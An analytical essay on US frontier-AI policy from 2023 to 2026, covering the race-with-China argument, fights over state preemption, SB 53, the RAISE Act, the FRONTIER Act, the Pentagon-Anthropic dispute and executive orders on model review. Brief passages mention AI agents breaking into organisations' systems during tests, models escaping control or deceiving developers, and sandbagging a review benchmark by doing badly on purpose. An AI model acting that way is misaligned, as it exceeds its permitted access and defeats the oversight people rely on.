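The White House made rivalry the theme of its July 2025 AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In it, the White House recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, but also said Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

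The same plan called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to examine frontier models for national security risks. Neither measure required anything of developers. Officials who believe in a race with China can evidently accept safety work when the government does it and companies can decline to take part.

### Attempts to override the states

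In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a clause in the main budget bill to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Texas senator who led the effort, listed China among those who hated the idea. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz had agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she withdrew because she feared it would still block laws protecting children and musicians. After she withdrew, even Cruz voted to remove the clause. Still, the moratorium's opponents included 17 Republican governors. It was so broad that it covered state laws on sexual deepfakes and children's chatbots, and it is hard to see how those laws would help China.

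A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed that year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump then acted without Congress, writing in Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that, to win, its AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He also asked his advisers to draft a law overriding state rules, this time with an exception for child safety.

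An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits and funding cuts. It set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that laws such as Colorado's lose their force where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

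Two states did retreat. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and on 14 May 2026, before any ruling, the governor signed a weaker law that relies mainly on notices to consumers. But Colorado had already postponed the 2024 law in 2025, before Trump's order, because local companies and the governor had doubts about it.

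Utah's bill dealt more directly with catastrophic risk. HB 286, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent, but went no further after the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate on 12 February 2026, calling the bill "unfixable". A president can put this kind of pressure on his own party without persuading anyone about China. The White House's opposition did Fiefia little harm. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

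On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework and asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The White House again cited the global race, arguing that conflicting state laws would make it harder for the United States to lead. Congress had not enacted the framework by early December 2026.

### The state laws that passed

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 uses the same measure of computing power that he had criticised in the earlier bill, so that objection was evidently not decisive. The duties on developers changed much more. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but the state doesn't decide how safe a model has to be. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

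New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law and signed it that December, about a week after Trump's order against state rules. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill treats as closely related to the other two. That bill, the FRONTIER Act, is included here for comparison:

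| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not law |
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ calculations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Companies with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years |
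| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | To the Commerce Department |
| Maximum ordinary penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |

The state laws are similar, which weakens the complaint about a "patchwork", at least for frontier safety. A developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will usually meet California's 15-day one too. The complaint is stronger for AI law in general. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, points to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they may keep to do so, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

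Opponents of all these laws could use the race argument. It did not stop SB 53 or the RAISE Act, probably because they impose only light duties. Connecticut's broader AI law, SB 5, also survived an industry request for a veto in May 2026.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill began as part of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to undergo outside audits every six months. In return, it would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Labour unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the freeze to challenge other state laws in court.

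Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split the draft into 11 bills. They introduced the safety part on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. It covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning. About 20,000 H100 chips would need five months to do that many calculations at ordinary efficiency, so the threshold excludes nearly every company that only uses AI.

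Duties grow with the size of the developer:

- **All frontier developers** publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. These include stolen model weights, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer.
- **Large developers** also publish a risk plan, follow it, and pay for a yearly outside audit of whether they do.
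- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, also submit to continuous assessment by a private organisation that the Commerce Department licenses.

The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to result from the model giving special help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If such a danger is imminent, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend work on the model or its release. A first order expires after 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after finding again that the danger is imminent. The bill also limits the government's emergency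 powers, because no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

One definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could reintroduce the race argument. Under the Act, licensed assessors judge whether precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that staying ahead of China is one of those benefits, and the definition doesn't clearly exclude it.

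The bill's supporters cite rivalry as a reason to regulate. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He argues that one clear set of rules costs developers less than many sets would, and that the smallest companies should be exempt. The bill would also apply to a Chinese developer that did business in the United States and trained a large enough model, although American officials would struggle to audit such a developer.

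The preemption clause, Section 9(b) of the July version, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. Trahan's office described the clause as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes, although the word "new" could suggest that existing laws would survive.

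On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, which sets a national minimum that states can exceed. California could keep SB 53 wherever it was stricter than the federal law, and could pass stricter laws. Companies would not get the single set of rules they want, and courts would have to decide which of two differently worded laws protects people more. The revised bill would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

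### After the midterms

Broad preemption has little chance of passing once Democratic leaders begin deciding in January which bills reach a vote in the House. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A strong federal law is still far from certain. Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 they normally need to end debate on a bill, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Republicans could refuse to support binding audits unless the bill overrides state laws, and many Democrats would reject that deal. If Congress deadlocks, the states will most likely continue to write the rules.

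Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, their first majority since 2011. They took full control of six more state governments and won attorney general's offices in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Iowa and Kansas. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, but many candidates campaigned on data centres and surveillance, which are separate issues from frontier safety. In Utah, which stayed Republican, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in 2027.

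In the House, members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, lead it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and it had more than two dozen members by 1 December. They plan to help write bills and to find out quickly what happened after an AI system malfunctions. A caucus has no formal powers, so it can't advance a bill itself. Its members say they want to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. Even the new supporters of safety rules therefore accept part of the race argument, though they reject the claim that the two aims conflict.

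### What the rules cost

Whether AI regulation conflicts with competing against China depends on how much the rules slow developers down. The best-known figure in the preemption debate doesn't measure this. In November 2025 Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimated that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue. He reasoned that without state laws, companies would adopt AI faster, become more productive and pay more tax. Broadband Breakfast notes that the result depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

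The estimate has to assume that state AI laws have a large effect on the economy. Federal taxes take about 17 per cent of national income, so an extra $561 billion in revenue implies roughly $3.3 trillion of additional output. State AI laws would have to reduce the output of the whole economy by a little under 1 per cent for a decade. Wagener counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but only a few of those concern frontier developers, so the estimate could be right about the others without being evidence about the effects of SB 53.

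Opponents rarely estimate the cost of a frontier safety law alone. Schruers argues that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most, which is plausible, but the main duties in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't apply to small businesses. As a rough estimate, suppose a developer employs 20 people at $500,000 each to write its plans, report incidents and deal with auditors. That would cost $10 million a year, or 2 per cent of revenue for a company just above California's threshold. Over three years it would cost $30 million, or 0.3 per cent of spending for a developer that spends $10 billion on AI in that time. Continuous assessment could make the true cost several times higher, but many large developers already publish safety plans voluntarily, so some of the cost is not new.

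The rules should also cause little delay, since neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act makes developers wait for permission to release a model. The longest delay would come from an emergency order, which would last 45 days, or about a fifth of China's average lag of seven months. A 90-day final order on top would bring the total delay to almost two-thirds of that lag. This would be a serious setback in a close race, but the government could issue such an order only after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

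American models kept their lead in 2026 with SB 53 in force, which is consistent with the law slowing American developers little, if at all. It may still have caused a small delay, and this experience is little evidence of how heavier rules, such as compulsory testing before release, would affect that lead.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Strategic need can also override limits a company sets for itself. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. Its terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

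On 27 February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" on 3 March. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. The Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, but these measures went well beyond ending a contract, because they also lost Anthropic business with other companies. The rest of the federal government may still buy from Anthropic.

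The Pentagon relied on two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and two courts reached different results, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under the first statute, which covers a risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. A company that openly enforces its contract terms did not fit that description. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute, which covers a risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court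 Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

This reasoning could apply far beyond surveillance and weapons, since every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. A company that insists on a safeguard the Pentagon rejects now risks losing military customers and contractors. This makes voluntary limits a less dependable substitute for law.

Competition with China has served as an argument for Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that the ruling could cut the government off from advanced AI while it competes with China, MeriTalk reports in *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They noted that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills. A think tank aligned with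 Trump cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI in support of the Pentagon, according to Foretek (2026) in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The Pentagon's ban remains in force in the meantime.

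## Warnings of catastrophe and US policy, 2023 to 2025

Many AI researchers and some AI company executives think the race argument leaves out the main danger, that frontier models could kill very large numbers of people. They made this case most publicly in the spring of 2023. That October, President Biden ordered frontier developers to report their safety tests to the government. The warnings may have led to the order, but officials also had other reasons to act. President Trump cancelled the order within 15 months.

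### How to tell whether a warning mattered

Five questions help to show whether a warning changed policy:

1. Had officials planned the measure before the warning?
2. Do they cite the warning as a reason?
3. Does something else explain the measure equally well?
4. Does it bind anyone?
5. Did it outlast the officials who introduced it?

A measure prompted by a warning can still change very little, because companies may ignore it or the next president may cancel it. Officials' reasons for adopting a measure are therefore only part of the question. Those reasons are also hard to establish, since officials like to describe their decisions as far-sighted.

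The chip controls of October 2022 can't have been a response to the public warnings of 2023. BIS issued the rule weeks before ChatGPT came out. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, recalls that he and a few colleagues arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power would be central to AI. They spent that year and the next preparing the controls, citing uses such as nuclear weapons and codebreaking. Buchanan now advises Anthropic, which favours chip controls, but the dates support his account.

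### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The first of those warnings, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called for every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier in March.

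In April, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, responded to the letter by telling a hearing that the greater risk was "taking a pause while our competitors leap ahead of us", according to TechTarget's *U.S. senator says pausing AI development a risk to U.S*. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND and a former Biden official, doubted that the country would know how to use a pause. But he wanted companies to report large computing clusters and any model above a certain size.

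This idea was older than the letter. Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, had asked senators on 8 March to consider a regulatory framework and requirements for tracking AI hardware. He spoke of cyberweapons, China's ambitions and pathogens far more destructive than natural ones. So the reporting duty that Biden adopted in October came at least partly from people who also feared a catastrophe, but described it as a security problem and asked for something a government could easily do.

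In the second public warning, a single sentence released on 30 May, hundreds of researchers and executives said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement proposed no particular measure, so nobody can judge it by whether governments adopted one. The clearest sign of its influence came from Britain, where Prime Minister Rishi Sunak read it out in a speech on 26 October, a week before he hosted a summit on AI safety.

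### What persuaded Biden

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would put safeguards on new AI systems before release (Fortune, 2024). They would protect their models' weights, develop ways to label AI-generated content and have outsiders test the models. Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May, so the talks began after the pause letter and before the extinction statement. The companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises, and some were already doing much of what they promised.

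*Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) is the best contemporary account of Biden's reasons for the order. Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording. Biden worried about older people falling for scam calls. Labour and civil rights groups were also pressing the White House to deal with harms AI was already causing.

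Neither Reed nor Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, mentions the pause letter or the extinction statement in that account. The closest thing in it to a warning of catastrophe is a *Mission: Impossible* film that Biden watched at Camp David, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed said Biden was already worried and the film made him more so. ChatGPT probably had a large influence too, because it alarmed both the people who signed the letters and the officials who read them.

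Fake voices explain why Biden wanted an order quickly and why he wanted labels on AI content, but not why he asked companies, in section 4 of the order, whether their models could copy themselves. In a September 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz demanded records from RAND about its part in writing the order. Citing Politico, he wrote that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" drafts, particularly for section 4. He also claimed that the order included all six actions that Alstott, a RAND researcher, had recommended to the Senate in September 2023. Cruz was attacking RAND, and a RAND spokesperson described its role as more modest, but Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped.

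The open letters may have made the White House more willing to listen to such advice. There is little direct evidence either way.

### The reporting duty

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It covered hiring, privacy and civil rights, among other subjects, and AGORA's database entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of*, classifies it as applying mainly to government agencies. The main duty it placed on developers concerned "dual-use foundation models", which the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. Its examples are models that help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, that find and exploit software weaknesses, or that escape human control through deception.

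Companies that trained or intended to train such models had to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. Until Commerce set limits of its own, the duty applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10²³ operations;
- any cluster of chips in one data centre that could do 10²⁰ operations per second.

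Outside estimates put GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the general threshold of 10²⁶. A cluster at the limit of 10²⁰ operations per second would have needed about 50,000 H100s, each capable of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, it would have reached the general threshold in about 12 days, though real training is several times slower. The first models that outsiders believe exceeded the general threshold came out in early 2025, just after Trump revoked the order.

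Biden could impose this duty without Congress under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence and demand information from it. Developers were legally required to report their test results, but they didn't have to pass the tests or wait for permission to release a model. In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring regular reports, but it hadn't finalised the rule when Biden left office.

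Rivalry with China also shaped the order. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The interim threshold was again 10²⁶ operations, so the government would have used the same figure to monitor American and foreign developers. The reporting requirement reflected an early form of the concern behind the remote access rule of 2026.

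### Bletchley and the new institute

Sunak's summit opened on 1 November at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, but it was the first time so many governments had jointly endorsed that judgement.

Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute the same day. CSIS's *U.S. Priorities for Domestic and International AI Governance with Ben Buchanan* counts the institute among the administration's biggest achievements in AI policy. Warnings of catastrophe are a likely reason for it, because testing models for dangerous abilities is what the people giving the warnings had asked for. But Britain had announced a similar institute six days earlier, and the United States would not have wanted to leave the field to an ally. The Commerce Department's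 standards agency, which housed the institute, had also published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, on instructions that Congress gave it two years before. (Pirate Wires credits Trump's first administration with starting national AI policy.)

Harris used "safety" broadly. In remarks at Bletchley that Cruz quotes, she gave disinformation as an example of "existential threats". This broad usage helped keep civil rights groups and people worried about extinction behind one policy, but it also gave Republicans who disliked the government's work on disinformation a reason to oppose the whole policy.

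### The reversal

Trump revoked Biden's order, as the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised. A RAND paper had warned in April 2024 that a new president could do this, and advised Congress to consider a law instead. Three days after the revocation, Trump ordered his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the old order (Federal Register, 2025).

In his last days in office, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that the next few years would determine both whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America won the AI race. The new administration took up only his concern about the race with China.

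Vice President JD Vance made the change plain in Paris in February 2025, at the third summit in the series begun at Bletchley. The French hosts had already dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Reuters reported that the American delegation would include no staff from the AI Safety Institute. The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration.

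On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. He said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Yet he kept the institute as the industry's main point of contact for testing, and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. His list did not include loss of human control, which Biden's order had named.

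### What survived

| Measure | Basis | Position at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to report models above 10²⁶ operations | Executive order under the Defense Production Act | Ended in January 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Decision by the Commerce Department | Still testing models as CAISI |
| Agreements of August 2024 to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Voluntary agreements | Still in use |
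| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Condition of federal research funding | Trump ordered a revision in May 2025, which was overdue |
| State duties on frontier developers | State law | In force in California from 1 January 2026; signed in New York |

No statute protected the institute (CAISI), and the companies could have left the testing agreements at any time. The institute and the agreements survived because the new administration had a use for them. CAISI could examine Chinese models as well as American ones, and officials who dismissed talk of extinction still worried about hackers and engineered diseases. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI more testing to do.

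The developers also had reasons to continue. Companies lack the classified knowledge about weapons that government testers have. In 2025 CAISI also found weaknesses in an OpenAI agent that could have let an attacker take control of it, and a company benefits from learning about such faults before its customers do.

The reporting duty had no such supporters. Companies gained nothing from it, and Cruz described the safety reports as the most alarming part of section 4. But its threshold of 10²⁶ operations stayed in use after the duty ended, because California and New York put it in their own laws.

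### Whether the warnings served large firms

In his letter, Cruz also made the more serious charge that the order would "protect powerful and established AI companies" from competition. Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic while RAND was helping with the order. RAND had also received $16 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) adds that Matheny had brought Buchanan into the White House from a Georgetown research centre that depended almost entirely on the same foundation. In Paris, Vance said that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit.

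The Los Angeles Times (2023) had raised a related suspicion that the extinction statement was a marketing ploy, since warning that a product might end the world implies that the product is powerful.

Buchanan replied to the Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and his senior staff. In the summer of 2020, before Anthropic existed, he had already argued publicly for the importance of computing power, which supports his defense. As the Examiner concedes, donors often support people who already agree with them. Hinton and Bengio had no AI company to protect when they signed the statement. The reporting duty was also poorly suited to keeping out small competitors, since no start-up could afford to train a model near the threshold.

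The companies' conduct suggests a narrower version of the charge. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. OpenAI later opposed California's SB 1047, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". If OpenAI wanted to use heavy regulation to shut out rivals, it soon abandoned that aim. Self-interest better explains why so many of the measures that companies supported were voluntary.

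### Weak instruments or a weak coalition

One explanation of this period is that the warnings changed policy, but through measures that the next president could cancel. Specialists who feared a catastrophe got a binding duty into federal policy within months, and it ended because Biden had imposed it by executive order. On this view, a statute with the same contents would probably still be in force. Buchanan says the administration also hired probably more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build its capacity for AI policy. He says separately that some of the people in the intelligence agencies who best understood AI no longer work there.

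The other explanation is that no lasting coalition formed around the warnings. Congress did not make the duty permanent in the 15 months between the order and Trump's return. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums on AI in the autumn of 2023, and the plan that followed in May 2024 emphasised research spending more than binding rules. Two senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed licences for powerful models, but their plan never reached a vote.

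The two explanations overlap, since Biden relied on an executive order partly because Congress was not ready to legislate. The second is stronger, because the institute was as easy to abolish as the reporting duty, but it had support from people who didn't share the fear of extinction, and it survived.

But the opposition may have been shallow too. Cruz's letter is mostly about censorship, and Republicans complained in their platform of left-wing ideas in the order as well as harm to innovation. By May 2026 Trump's advisers were close to adopting many of Biden's AI policies, according to Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026). This suggests they may have mainly objected to the other policies in Biden's order rather than rejected the warnings on their merits.

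## Warnings, incidents and US policy in 2026

The Trump administration took a stronger interest in frontier models in 2026, after one proved alarmingly good at finding weaknesses in software. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on government access to such models. A second episode began in July, when AI agents broke into real organisations during tests. By the end of September, it had led to a safety accord between the White House and six companies. The five questions used to examine the Biden years also apply to these two episodes.

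### Mythos and the draft order

A "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and so has had no days to fix. Whoever finds one first can use it against everyone who runs the software. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos only to selected partners, including large technology companies and banks, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic added 150 organisations on the day Trump signed the order, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could also find and exploit serious flaws by itself. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* calls the two models the catalyst for the order.

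The administration first considered a stricter order than the one Trump signed. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, and that an early draft would have required government review of models before release. By late May the review had become voluntary.

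*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump planned to sign that version on 21 May and that the White House had already invited AI executives to the ceremony. He called off the signing hours beforehand because he feared that the order would slow innovation and that the United States might lose its lead over China as a result. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, says that David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as Trump's AI "czar", had reportedly raised concerns.

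The delay lasted 12 days. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May.

### What changed before Trump signed

BGR found only two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order, so the other clauses in this comparison were apparently the same in both:

| Clause | May draft | Order of 2 June |
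| --- | --- | --- |
| Government access before other trusted partners get the model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult its standards agency directly | Agencies consult the standards agency through the Commerce Secretary |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Deciding which models count | Classified benchmark | Classified benchmark |
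| Licences for new models | Apparently the same as the signed order | No authority to require them |

Some industry officials had wanted a window of only 14 days, so they did not get everything they asked for. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks might have won the delay but lost the larger fight, since Trump signed practically the same document. If the reports of an early compulsory draft are right, however, the developers had already secured their biggest gain, voluntary terms, before Sacks stepped in. His objections on the eve of the signing can explain only the shorter window.

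The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how the review should work:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides this with the help of the classified benchmark.
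2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order separately creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies can check reported software flaws and distribute fixes. It also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities improve their cyber defences.

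Trump's order covers models based only on their skill at cyberattacks. A model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, or that could escape its developer's control, is not covered unless it is also highly capable at cyberattacks. Biden's 2023 order covered all three dangers and required developers to report their test results. Trump's order binds federal agencies, which had to strengthen their own networks within 30 days, but only asks developers to cooperate. It improves on Biden's in one way, by letting government experts examine a model themselves, if its developer agrees, instead of relying on the developer's account of it.

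It is much less clear what happens if they find something alarming. The order gives them no power to delay a release, and expressly rules out reading its terms as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". To delay one, they would have to persuade the developer or use another law. According to Mondaq, participation may become close to compulsory in practice, because refusing could make security agencies suspicious of a company and damage its reputation.

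The argument about competition had some merit. A 90-day delay would use up about two-fifths of the average American lead of seven months, and a 30-day delay about a seventh. But a government review need not delay a release if the developer does its own testing at the same time. By the time Trump signed, Anthropic had also chosen to keep Mythos from the public for more than 30 days. For a model like that, the longer review window might have added little delay and given officials more time to find flaws.

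### The secret framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that they had finished it and would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The White House had still not published the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, which adds that neither the government nor the companies have to release a review's results or even confirm that it took place.

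At least one company has used the process. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in early September that the company had submitted its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and found the review "productive". AFP reports that Astra's release began on 3 September, 30 days after the White House meeting. If the review began only after that meeting, the government had at most 30 days with the model before release. Nobody outside the process can tell what the reviewers found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

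The US government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Developers could escape review by training a model to do badly on a published test, and a foreign government could learn which skills worry the NSA most. These reasons apply much less to procedural rules, such as who may take part and how the government protects a company's secrets.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the secret framework. Large companies had received a preview, but developers of open-source models mostly had not. Critics accused Biden's order of protecting large firms. That complaint is stronger against the new framework, because only some competitors have seen it, whereas anyone could read Biden's rules.

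### The break-ins and the calls to slow down

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. On 29 September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

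Also in July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The 2023 pause letter had asked laboratories to stop some of their work for six months. The new request is easier for a government to accept because it doesn't require American developers to stop while China continues. Neither the accord nor the task force that followed took up the request.

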